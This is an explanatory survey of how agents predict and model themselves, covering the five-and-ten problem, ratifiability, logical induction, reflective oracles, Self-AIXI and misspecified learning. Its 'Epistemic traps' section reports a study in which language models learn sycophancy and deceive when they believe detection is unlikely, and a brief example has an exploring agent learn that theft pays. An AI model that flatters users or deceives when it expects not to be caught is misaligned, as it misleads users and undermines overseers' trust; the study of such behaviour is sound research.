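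## How far an agent can predict its own choices

A robot's self-model will be incomplete even if its designer doesn't leave out details to save memory. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, so its self-model has to fit inside the agent. Its future choices are especially hard to include, because predicting a choice can change it.

### Why a complete self-model doesn't fit

According to *Embedded Agency*, a model that covered every detail of the world would also cover the agent, and that part of the model would have to be as large as the agent itself. Suppose a robot's memory has 1,000 bits, and 900 of them hold its self-model. The other 100 bits could have any of 2¹⁰⁰ settings without changing the self-model, so the self-model can't show which setting they actually have.

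The robot can still store its whole program, which may be much smaller than everything it remembers. A program can even contain a full description of itself, using the same technique as code that prints its own code. But the robot can have its program without knowing what the program will do. If the program includes the step "simulate this program to see what it chooses", each simulation reaches that step and starts another, so none of them finishes. The robot needs a shortcut, such as a summary of its past behaviour.

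A forecast of an agent's choice can also fail because the agent reads it and then does something else, and more memory and speed would not prevent this. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to mapping a road that is still being built, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Suppose a robot at a fork reads a forecast of which path it will take, and always takes the other one. Any forecast it reads that names a path will be wrong, however powerful the computer that made it. Someone who keeps the forecast secret can still predict the robot's choice correctly every time.

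A more obedient robot might go left on reading "left" and right on reading "right". Either forecast would then come true, and whoever wrote the forecast would control which way the robot went.

A forecast that gives probabilities can be accurate even if the contrary robot reads it. Suppose the robot goes left if the forecast gives "left" less than a 50% chance, goes right if the forecast gives more, and tosses a coin at exactly 50%. A forecast of 50% is then accurate. Several of the theories below use the same idea.

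### The five-and-ten problem

Even a correct forecast can spoil a choice. In the five-and-ten problem from *Embedded Agency*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it already knows that it will take the $10, it gives taking the $5 a probability of zero. The usual formula for what would happen if it took the $5 then breaks down:

$$P(\text{gets \$5}\mid\text{takes \$5})=\frac{P(\text{gets \$5 and takes \$5})}{P(\text{takes \$5})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

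An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it knows its own program and that it will receive whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent will therefore take the $5 if it finds a proof of the statement *P*, "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

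1. Suppose *P* has a proof that the agent can find. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
4. Therefore, if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent can prove this by going through the same steps.
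5. Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, covers exactly this situation. If □*P* means "*P* has a proof", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P$$

6. It follows that *P* has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent's reasoning is valid, and *P* is true. But the second half of *P* is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it doesn't show what the agent would get if it did. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof remains valid.

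*Embedded Agency* describes several possible repairs. In one, the agent could look for short proofs first and act on whatever it learns about both bills. This works in a simple world, where the agent can easily prove that the $10 bill pays $10. In a world that pays the same amounts but has a more complicated program, the correct proof gets longer while the misleading one stays short.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own choice doesn't reliably help either. Suppose an agent always goes left, and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going left earns 5 points. Going right would earn an undamaged agent 10 points, but a damaged one would lose 100. The agent therefore expects −100 from going right and keeps going left. Its estimate stays correct because only a damaged agent goes right.

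A better fix is to make the agent try each action occasionally. If it picks a bill at random in 2% of rounds, it will take the $10 about 10 times in 1,000 rounds even while it prefers the $5, and it can learn what the $10 pays. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds.

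Exploration can still mislead an agent. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer may overlook a small chance of random theft, so the agent gets the job, occasionally steals, and learns that stealing increases its reward. If it then makes stealing its normal policy, interviewers will see this in its program and won't hire it.

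### Levi's ban on self-prediction

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is currently choosing between. One of his arguments relies on the premise that an option is no longer open once the agent is certain that it won't take it. Suppose a robot choosing between $5 and $10 knows that it always chooses rationally, and has worked out that the $10 is the better choice. It can then be certain that it won't take the $5, so it would have only one option left and nothing to decide.

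He also gave an argument based on betting. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 10% chance that it will turn right at a fork. By the usual test of belief, 1 point is a fair price for a ticket that pays 10 points if it turns right. But once the robot owns the ticket, it can turn right and collect the 10 points. Because the robot can make the ticket pay out, the price it would pay doesn't measure how likely it thought a right turn was.

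James Joyce, another philosopher, replied in 2002 that this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure such beliefs. Selling the robot a ticket changes its decision, but the robot may have had a reasonable belief before anyone offered the ticket. If it has turned left on 900 of its last 1,000 visits, it has good evidence that it will turn left again. It can use that evidence and still deliberate if it is ready to revise the forecast as it makes up its mind. Turning right remains an option as long as the robot can turn right if it decides to, however unlikely that is.

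Under Levi's ban, an agent could still predict its later choices, as the sophisticated film-goer does when it foresees that it will give in during the third week. The agent could also ask what would probably be true if it chose a particular option.

### The Psychopath Button

Sometimes an agent needs to consider what its choice reveals about itself. In a 2007 example from the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, and he is fairly sure that he isn't one. But he thinks that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan thinks Paul clearly shouldn't press it.

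Suppose Paul gets 0 points for leaving the button alone, 10 for pressing it if he is not a psychopath, and −100 for pressing it if he is. If he starts out 1% confident that he is a psychopath, pressing seems to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9 points. But if deciding to press would make him 90% confident that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100, or −89 points.

Pressing is therefore not ratifiable, like marking the statement in the high-stakes exam that Barnett uses to explain Moore's paradox. An action *a* is ratifiable if, for every alternative *b*,

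$$\sum_s P(s\mid \text{I choose }a)\,U(a,s)\;\ge\;\sum_s P(s\mid \text{I choose }a)\,U(b,s)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of affairs, such as Paul being a psychopath, and *U* is the reward for an action in that state. Both sides use the probabilities the agent would have if it supposed it would choose *a*. For pressing, the left side is −89 and the right side is 0, so the condition fails.

It also fails for not pressing the button. Suppose deciding not to press would lower Paul's confidence that he is a psychopath to 0.5%. Pressing would then be worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 100, or 9.45 points, which is more than the 0 points for not pressing. So whichever choice Paul expects to make, he has a reason to make the other.

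On Joyce's approach, Paul keeps revising his forecast of his own choice until it no longer gives him a reason to revise it. If *q* is the probability that he will press, the probability that he is a psychopath is 0.9*q* + 0.005(1 − *q*). The two options look equally good to him when this probability is 1/11, which happens when *q* is about 9.6%. Anyone who agrees with Egan will find this unsatisfying, because Paul would then have no reason not to press.

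Evidential decision theory gives Egan's answer more directly. An agent that follows this theory rates each action by how well things would probably go if it took that action, so it compares −89 for pressing with 0 for not pressing. It needs to know what its choices would reveal about it, but doesn't need to predict which choice it will make.

### What reward learners settle on

A learning agent can end up with ratifiable choices without reasoning about itself. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied problems in which rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Self-driving cars face such problems. If a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers can't tell which days those are and treat it normally. Once they learn that every car of that type is always careful, they may start cutting it off.

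Bell and colleagues considered agents that learn how much reward to expect from each action and increasingly favour the best-looking one, as Q-learning and Sarsa do. They proved that if such an agent's estimates become accurate and its policy π settles down, the policy must be ratifiable in every state *s* that the agent keeps visiting:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\;q_\pi(a\mid s)=\max_b q_\pi(b\mid s)$$

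In this formula, *q* is the average total reward that follows an action if the agent otherwise keeps to its policy. If some other action were better, the agent would eventually find out and change its policy.

A ratifiable policy need not be a good one. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that contains a smaller prize. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not its choice on any particular occasion. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability *p*, it averages 10*p* points when it does so and 10*p* + 5 when it takes both. An agent that always took only the closed box would get 10 each time. But whatever *p* is, taking both looks 5 points better, so if the agent settles on a policy, it will be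 to always take both, which earns only 5. Its estimates are accurate for its own policy, but they don't show how the rewards would change under a different one.

In other problems, the best policy is ratifiable but some learners can't settle on it. In Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and it gets 10 points if it survives. Death goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. If the agent stays with probability *p*, Death goes to Damascus with probability *p*, so staying is worth 10(1 − *p*) points and fleeing is worth 10*p*. These are equal only when *p* is 50%, where the agent averages 5 points, the best it can do. A learner that nearly always picks whichever action currently looks best can't settle on that policy.

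A *softmax* learner chooses each action with a probability that rises gradually with the action's estimated value. In simulations of a version of the problem where the best policy is to flee two thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues also designed a game in which softmax learners almost surely never settle. It has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. When a learner gets close to that policy, the rewards push it away. Bell and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and a loss counts ten times as much as a win. In their simulations, agents that mostly played the move that looked best kept switching between rock, paper and scissors, and each cycle took longer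 than the last. They have not proved that the cycling continues forever.

If an agent never settles, the overall record of its choices may be a poor guide to what it will do next, however long the record is.

### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published the logical inductor, an algorithm that can form accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or disproved, including statements about its own probabilities.

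The algorithm works like a market. Each statement has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, and simple programs trade at these prices. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved an introspection theorem about logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims much as a market sets prices. Suppose an inductor gives a 10% probability to the claim that some distant digit of π is 7. In the long run, it becomes nearly certain that its own probability for claims like this lies between 9% and 11%. It may remain uncertain whether that probability is just above or just below 10%.

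This small uncertainty lets the inductor handle statements that would otherwise be paradoxical, such as "my probability for this statement is below 50%". If the price is below 50%, the statement is true and traders buy, which raises the price. If the price is 50% or more, the statement is false and they sell. As the inductor works on new versions of the statement, its price approaches 50%, and traders can no longer profit by guessing whether it is above or below 50%.

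A self-trust theorem covers the inductor's future beliefs. If *n* is today, *m* is a later day and φ is a statement, then roughly

$$P_n\big(\varphi\mid P_m(\varphi)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

For example, if the inductor assumes that it will later be more than 80% confident of a statement, then under that assumption it is now at least about 80% confident of the statement. This resembles van Fraassen's Reflection principle, but the theorem covers only the future beliefs of the same algorithm after more computation. It therefore gives no reason to trust the computer's later output if someone tampers with the computer in the meantime.

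Accurate self-prediction is a conclusion of the theorems rather than an assumption, but they give no useful limit on how long it takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to be practical. The algorithm also only forms beliefs, so an agent that used it to make decisions would still need good estimates for actions it never takes, and could face the five-and-ten problem.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Each query specifies a program and a probability, and the oracle reports whether the program's chance of outputting 1 is above that probability. The answer must be correct unless the two are exactly equal, in which case it may be random.

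Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program has more than a 50% chance of outputting 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because the program would always do the opposite. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program has exactly a 50% chance of outputting 1, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

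*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses reflective oracles to give agents a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent's hypotheses include the true one. This is hard to achieve when agents reason about each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If neither player randomises and each learns to predict the other, the losing player will want to switch. A reflective oracle can make heads and tails look equally good to both players, so that they are willing to randomise.

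An ordinary computer can approximate some of these oracles more and more closely, but it can never determine how close the approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues doubt that separate players would share an oracle. They find the assumption more sensible for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

### Self-AIXI and its assumptions

Self-AIXI is an agent of this single, self-predicting kind. The original AIXI assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, whereas Self-AIXI learns from its own history what it tends to do. With *h* for that history, Catt and colleagues define its choice as

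$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

Here ξ is a weighted mixture of the environments the agent might be in, and ζ is a weighted mixture of the policies it might be following. *Q* is the reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* now and then behaves as ζ predicts. The agent optimises only its current action, but each choice goes into its history, so it gradually learns to predict its own improvements.

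A wrong prediction can prevent an agent from learning how it would actually choose. Suppose the agent chooses between two doors. The right door always gives 6 points, while the left door leads to a second choice, between 10 points and 0. The agent would in fact take the 10, but it has no record of itself making that choice and predicts only a 50% chance that it would. It therefore values the left door at 5 points and takes the right one, so it may never find out that its prediction was wrong.

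Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI on average, under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's own policy is in its mixture. The second, roughly, is that the agent's later behaviour isn't much further from optimal after actions it wouldn't take than after those it would. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the second assumption, apart from some exotic cases, but have not proved it. The example with the doors shows what could go wrong if that assumption doesn't hold.

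Later work dealt with these assumptions separately. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set of policies and proved that it contains Self-AIXI's own, but they left the second assumption open. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) repeat Wyeth's point that the assumptions in the original proof are unjustified. They replace the second one by making the agent explore at random.

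In the doors example, an exploring agent would sometimes go through the left door, where it would usually see itself choose the 10. If it started at 50% and estimated its chance of choosing well with the same formula as the slip log, one success would raise the estimate to 2/3. The left door would then look worth about 6.7 points, more than the right door. Kim and Lee prove that if Self-AIXI explores and has a grain of truth, its performance eventually comes close to the best possible. How close it comes depends on how often it explores.

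An agent called AIQI has no separate model of itself or of its environment. It learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action. That total depends partly on its own later actions, but AIQI doesn't predict those actions separately. For example, performance might be scored from 0 to 1, with each later reward counting 90% as much as the one before. To guarantee that AIQI eventually gets within 0.1 of the best possible score, the proof requires it to explore on at most one step in 1,000 and predict its rewards over at least the next 66 steps.

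AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because the correct predictions depend on its own policy. If it learns from another agent's history, it may learn how much reward follows each action when the other agent makes the later choices. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then fail to learn a nearly optimal policy even where AIXI would succeed.

Catt and colleagues also tested whether self-prediction is useful in practice. They compared two simplified agents that planned by running 500 simulations of possible futures at each step. One filled in its own later actions at random, and the other predicted them from its record. Each agent played each of five small games once, for 10,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

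| Game | Random later actions | Self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Self-prediction clearly helped in the last three games and made no significant difference in the first two. With one run per game, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The random planner can reach the best performance with more data and computing time, so the main benefit of self-prediction was to reduce how much of both the agent needed.

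### Predicting others by predicting oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that use a single model to predict their own actions and everything else, as in the joint version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter examined. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

This matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players can cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that is 90% sure its opponent will choose as it does expects 2.7 points from cooperating (0.9 × 3) and 1.4 from defecting (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5), so it cooperates.

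Cooperating is not ratifiable here. If the agent supposes that it will cooperate, it is 90% sure that its opponent will too, and then defecting would be worth 4.6. So if a learner of the kind Bell and colleagues studied played against an opponent that always shared its policy, it could settle only on defecting. It would get 1 point a round, while two agents that cooperated would get 3 each.

For much of their analysis, Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agents have a grain of truth. They prove that, under this assumption, each agent's policy becomes nearly optimal by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. They also prove that a suitable prediction system exists that can reason consistently about worlds containing agents that use the same system. This system is an alternative to reflective oracles.

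The agent can still be wrong at first about how similar the other player is to it. With the payoffs above, it cooperates as long as it is more than 5/7 (about 71%) sure that the other player will make the same choice. Against an opponent that always defects, it gets 0 points a round instead of 1 until its confidence falls below that level.

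## Whether experience corrects a false self-model

The cooperating agent eventually notices that its opponent always defects, because it considered this possible from the start. If an agent's model is misspecified, none of its hypotheses is true, so more data can only lead it to the one that fits best. Which data it gets also depends on its own actions.

### The least bad fit

Suppose a robot has a true slip chance of 2.5% per step but can consider only two values, 0.1% and 10%, which it starts out thinking equally likely. It walks 1,000 steps on the practice floor and slips 25 times. That result is about 650,000 times as probable with a slip chance of 10% as with one of 0.1%, so the robot becomes almost certain that its slip chance is 10%. The 0.1% figure is closer to the truth in percentage points, but a Bayesian learner compares hypotheses by how probable they make the data, and a robot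 with a 0.1% slip chance would hardly ever slip 25 times in 1,000 steps.

The robot now estimates its chance of slipping at four times the true value, and further practice will only make it more certain of that estimate. It still takes the best route at the cliff with the 14-step detour, but where the detour is 40 steps, it loses about 9 points a run.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such a learner can end up when its own actions produce its data. Let σ(*x*) be how often the agent takes action *x*, *Q*(*y* | *x*) the true probability that *y* follows, and *Q*_θ(*y* | *x*) the probability of *y* according to hypothesis θ. The misfit of θ is

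$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

It is zero if θ gives the right probabilities for every action the agent takes, and positive otherwise. The policy σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold a belief μ, a set of weights on its hypotheses, such that

$$\sigma(x)>0\Rightarrow x\in\arg\max_{x'}\mathbb{E}_\mu[\text{reward}\mid x'],\qquad \mu(\theta)>0\Rightarrow\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}K(\sigma,\theta')$$

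In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, every action the agent takes looks best to it, and it gives weight only to the hypotheses it has that best fit the resulting data. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, requires correct beliefs instead. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, though it may never settle.

An action the agent never takes has σ(*x*) = 0, so it adds nothing to the misfit. The agent can keep any belief about that action that its hypotheses allow. For instance, the overcautious robot always takes the short detour, so it gets no evidence from the edge against its 20% figure.

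A misspecified model can still lead to the best action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker pays a progressive tax but believes the rate is the same at every income. If the worker mistakes the average rate for the rate on extra income, they work too hard. If their model also allows for a fixed charge, they learn the correct expected rate on extra income at the level they earn, and so work the optimal amount despite being wrong about the tax schedule as a whole.

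### Overconfidence that data don't correct

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied an agent that is certain of too high a figure for its own ability. It learns about its surroundings, and its mistake about itself distorts what it learns. In one version of their model, with random noise left out, the agent's output is

$$\text{output}=a+b-(e-b)^2$$

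where *a* is its ability, *b* is an outside condition it doesn't know, and *e* is its effort. The best effort equals *b*, so the agent sets its effort to its current estimate of *b*. Suppose that its true ability is 0 and *b* is 1, which makes the highest possible output 1, but the agent is sure that its ability is 0.16.

1. The agent starts with the correct estimate, 1. It expects an output of 1.16 and gets 1.
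2. It can't explain the shortfall by its ability, so it concludes that conditions are worse than it thought. With effort still at 1, an estimate of about 0.86 accounts for the results.
3. It lowers its effort to 0.86 to match. Output falls to 0.98, but it now expects 1.02, so it lowers its estimate again, to about 0.82.
4. Each reduction in effort lowers output further, and the estimate keeps falling by smaller amounts towards 0.8.

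At an effort of 0.8, the agent expects to produce 0.16 + 0.8 = 0.96, and it does produce 1 − (0.8 − 1)² = 0.96. Its forecast is exactly right, so it has no reason to change anything, and it loses 0.04 in every round. It loses this output because it can adjust its effort to what it learns. If its effort had been fixed at 1, it would have stopped learning at the second step, while its estimate was still wrong, but it would have lost no output.

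(The two figures also match at an estimate of 0.2, but the model requires a gentler loss than the squared one has so far from the best effort.)

Now suppose the agent is sure that its ability is −0.16. Output is better than it expects, so it raises its estimate of *b* and works too hard. The excess effort lowers output, which limits how far the estimate rises. The estimate settles at about 1.14, and the agent loses about 0.02 per round, half as much as the overconfident agent. The gap between their losses widens for larger errors about ability.

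| Size of the error about ability | Overconfident: estimate of *b* | Loss per round | Underconfident: estimate of *b* | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 1.08 | 0.007 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 1.14 | 0.020 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 1.20 | 0.040 |

Heidhues and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, an underconfident agent never loses more than the size of its error about ability, while an overconfident agent can lose any multiple of that error. They also show that the overconfident agent ends up further from the truth when mistakes about effort matter more. If the squared term counts one and a half times as much, the estimate settles at 0.73 instead of 0.8, and the loss rises from 0.04 to about 0.11.

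Overconfidence can even make an agent give up on a task too early. Suppose the agent can switch to another task that always yields a reward of 0.98. It starts with the original task because it expects a reward of 1.16. Once its forecast has fallen to 0.96, it switches, although the original task would yield 1 if the agent chose the right effort.

Once its beliefs and actions have settled, even a careful agent would not notice that something was wrong unless it varied its effort. Heidhues and colleagues let the agent use unlimited past data to compare the random errors it infers with those it should expect, and at that point the two match perfectly. If it tried an effort of 1, however, it would expect a result of 0.92 and get 1.

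Even then, an agent that is certain of its ability can't draw the right conclusion. If it had treated both *a* and *b* as unknown, it could have worked out that *a* is 0 and *b* is 1 from its average output at just two levels of effort (0.96 at effort 0.8 and 1 at effort 1). Designers who want an agent to correct its self-model therefore need to give it some doubt about its ability as well as a reason to experiment.

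An agent's error about its own ability is harmless if only the combination of ability and outside conditions matters. Suppose two robots lift a crate together, and their success depends on the sum of their grip strengths. A robot that overestimates its own grip by 10 newtons will come to underestimate its partner's by the same amount. Its estimate of the sum will be correct, so it will be right about which crates to attempt.

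An agent may also become overconfident without starting out that way. In another version of the model, it is unsure of its ability at first but overstates its own contribution to the results. If it overstates that contribution by 0.32, it eventually becomes certain that its ability is 0.16, and then makes the same mistakes as before. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, leaves out this bias. His agents are Bayesian and start with correct expectations of their ability, yet some stay overconfident or underconfident. They choose how much effort to make based on how able they think they are, so their beliefs affect the results they learn from.

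The laboratory study *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory of Heidhues and colleagues. Letting biased people experiment and gather new information didn't improve their beliefs, and sometimes made those beliefs worse.

### Epistemic traps in language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the same theory in *Epistemic Traps* to explain why language models flatter and deceive. They argue that such behaviour can be rational for an agent whose model is wrong, and that the behaviour then prevents the agent from correcting that model.

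Their first example is sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are mistaken. The agent can either agree or correct the user, and it wants approval. Users approve of agreement with probability *p*_S and of honest correction with probability *p*_H. These are separate facts, but the agent assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, its best-fitting estimate of how often users approve of agreement is

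$$\theta^*=\pi\,p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

and it prefers to agree whenever this is above 50%. Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. An agent that always agrees correctly learns the 60%, infers that only 40% of corrections would win approval, and goes on agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns the 80% and goes on correcting. The agreeing agent never sees the evidence that would change its mind.

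If users approve of fewer than half of corrections and fewer than half of agreements, neither habit lasts. Each answer earns less approval than the agent expected and makes the other look better, so the agent alternates between them. Honesty is the only possible long-run outcome when users approve of more than half of corrections and fewer than half of agreements. An agent with a correct model would be honest whenever corrections won more approval than agreement.

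The sycophantic agent is wrong about its users, whereas the second example is closer to a false self-model because the agent misjudges its chance of getting away with deception, which depends partly on its skill. Successful deception earns 100 points, getting caught loses 100, and honesty earns 10, so deception has the higher expected reward only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An agent that can't represent any chance above 10% expects at least 80 points from deceiving, however often it is caught. An agent that can't represent any chance below 90% never tries to deceive, so when nobody is watching it earns 10 points instead of 100. Its false belief is useful to its designers but lowers its reward.

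Xu and colleagues tested both examples on models from six families: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They ran more than 30,000 trials, with over 1.5 million interactions in total. The models learned only from a record of the last ten rounds, included in their prompts.

In the sycophancy test, a simulated user stated a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model either agreed or corrected the user. The researchers tried 100 combinations of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each. When users mostly approved of corrections and mostly disapproved of agreement, the typical rate of agreement was close to zero in all six models. When users usually approved of both answers, results varied widely from run to run. The models switched answers most often when users usually disapproved of both.

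These results fit the theory, but they also fit a much simpler rule, which is to repeat an answer that won approval and change one that didn't. An agent following that rule would also switch often when both answers usually failed and tend to stick with either when both usually succeeded, without needing any beliefs about users. A ten-round memory could produce some of the same effects, since a model that has agreed ten times in a row has no record of what happens when it disagrees.

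The deception test used 11 detection rates, from 0 to 100%, and three kinds of prompt. Models with the overconfident prompt deceived in nearly every round, even when they were always caught, while those with the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when detection was impossible. A third group, whose estimate of the detection risk could range from 10% to 60%, deceived less as detection became more likely, but often still deceived in some rounds once the detection rate passed 45%.

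This test gives weaker support, because the overconfident prompt told the model that it believed the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that kept deceiving after many failures was doing what the prompt described. The pessimistic prompt also made safety the model's highest priority, so it changed the model's goals as well as its beliefs. The experiment shows that instructions can make a language model disregard the results of its actions, but not that models develop such fixed beliefs in training.

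Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should design what an agent is able to believe, as well as what it is rewarded for. They call this subjective model engineering. For instance, developers could build a component that can't output a risk estimate below some minimum, train models on more examples of failure and caution, or remove the circuits that represent low risks.

A designed starting belief that no evidence can change is itself a misspecified model, so it protects only against dangers the designers foresaw. The minimum believed chance of getting caught must also be high enough for the stakes. If successful deception earned 2,000 points instead of 100, an agent that believed it had a 90% chance of getting caught would choose to deceive, because it would expect 110 points from deception and 10 from honesty.

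### What a generally capable agent must have learned

All the agents in these examples have narrow jobs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks can't be badly wrong about what its actions do. The tasks are sequences of up to *n* stages, such as "reach the door, then open it", or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but on every task ψ it must satisfy a limit on its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

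$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi')$$

If δ is 0.1, for example, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best policy would. Now let *P* be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. Someone who sees only how the agent behaves when given different tasks can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

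In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices that amount to bets. Suppose a robot on the practice floor can press a left-hand button, after which it must slip at most *k* times in 1,000 steps, or a right-hand button, after which it must slip more than *k* times. A robot with a 2.5% slip chance does best by pressing right when *k* is small and left when *k* is large, switching at about 25, so an observer can estimate the slip chance from its choices. With δ at 0.1 and tasks of up to 1,001 stages, the formula puts the estimate within about 0.74 percentage points of the truth, which rules out a robot that acts as if it never slips.

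An agent that cares only about the next state is an exception. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal while its behaviour reveals nothing about these probabilities. To choose between two footholds, for example, it only has to know which is firmer, not how likely it is to slip on either.

The theorem is consistent with the results on overconfidence. It describes what an agent must have learned if it is generally capable, but doesn't guarantee that experience will make an agent generally capable. The agent that settled on an effort of 0.8 would fail if tested on a wider set of tasks. For example, if it had to bet on whether its average output at an effort of 1 would be above or below 0.95, it would choose "below" and lose.

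Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some tasks, so none met the theorem's condition. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer tasks.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to agents that observe only part of their surroundings. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average. Suppose one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that takes the worse bet 30% of the time succeeds 60% of the time. That is 20% less often than if it always took the better bet, so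 its regret is 20%. A limit on regret therefore limits how often the agent can take the worse bet when the odds clearly favour the other.

Richens and colleagues prove the theorem only for an agent's knowledge of its environment, so applying it to the agent's knowledge of itself is an inference. But the theorem's probabilities describe what happens when this particular agent acts, and they depend on its body. It therefore seems that a generally capable robot must have learned, in effect, how often it slips, how far it can reach and how much it can lift, if its tasks depend on these things.

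The inference doesn't extend to the rest of the self-model. A robot could predict its slips perfectly without learning whether its foot or the floor causes them, since either cause might produce the same observations. The theorem also concerns what would follow from each action, not which action the agent will choose.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has correct beliefs about its beliefs. Richens and colleagues say that the model is present in the agent's policy, which doesn't settle how the agent uses it or what the agent knows. A robot could pass every test of walking even if its planner uses 2.5% while its log lists zero. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish between internal states if the difference never affects whether it achieves its goals.

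### Errors that hide their own evidence

An agent can most easily correct a false belief about itself through ordinary experience when it often does what the belief is about, can see the result, and has the true hypothesis among those it considers. A robot that walks every day and logs its slips will learn how likely it is to slip, unless its designers have ruled out the correct probability.

Underestimates of one's abilities are harder to correct if they stop the agent from trying. A robot that wrongly believes it can't lift a crate won't try, so it has no failed prediction to learn from. If it overrates its grip, it drops the crate and finds out. Overconfidence does more damage in the model by Heidhues and colleagues, but their agent works in every round and can blame its poor results on something else. Underconfidence may last longer than overconfidence when an agent can decline to act.

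An agent that occasionally explores can find many errors in its self-model, but exploration does not reveal a false record of its own beliefs. A robot whose log of its beliefs is wrong can find the error only by comparing the log with its planner or its choices.

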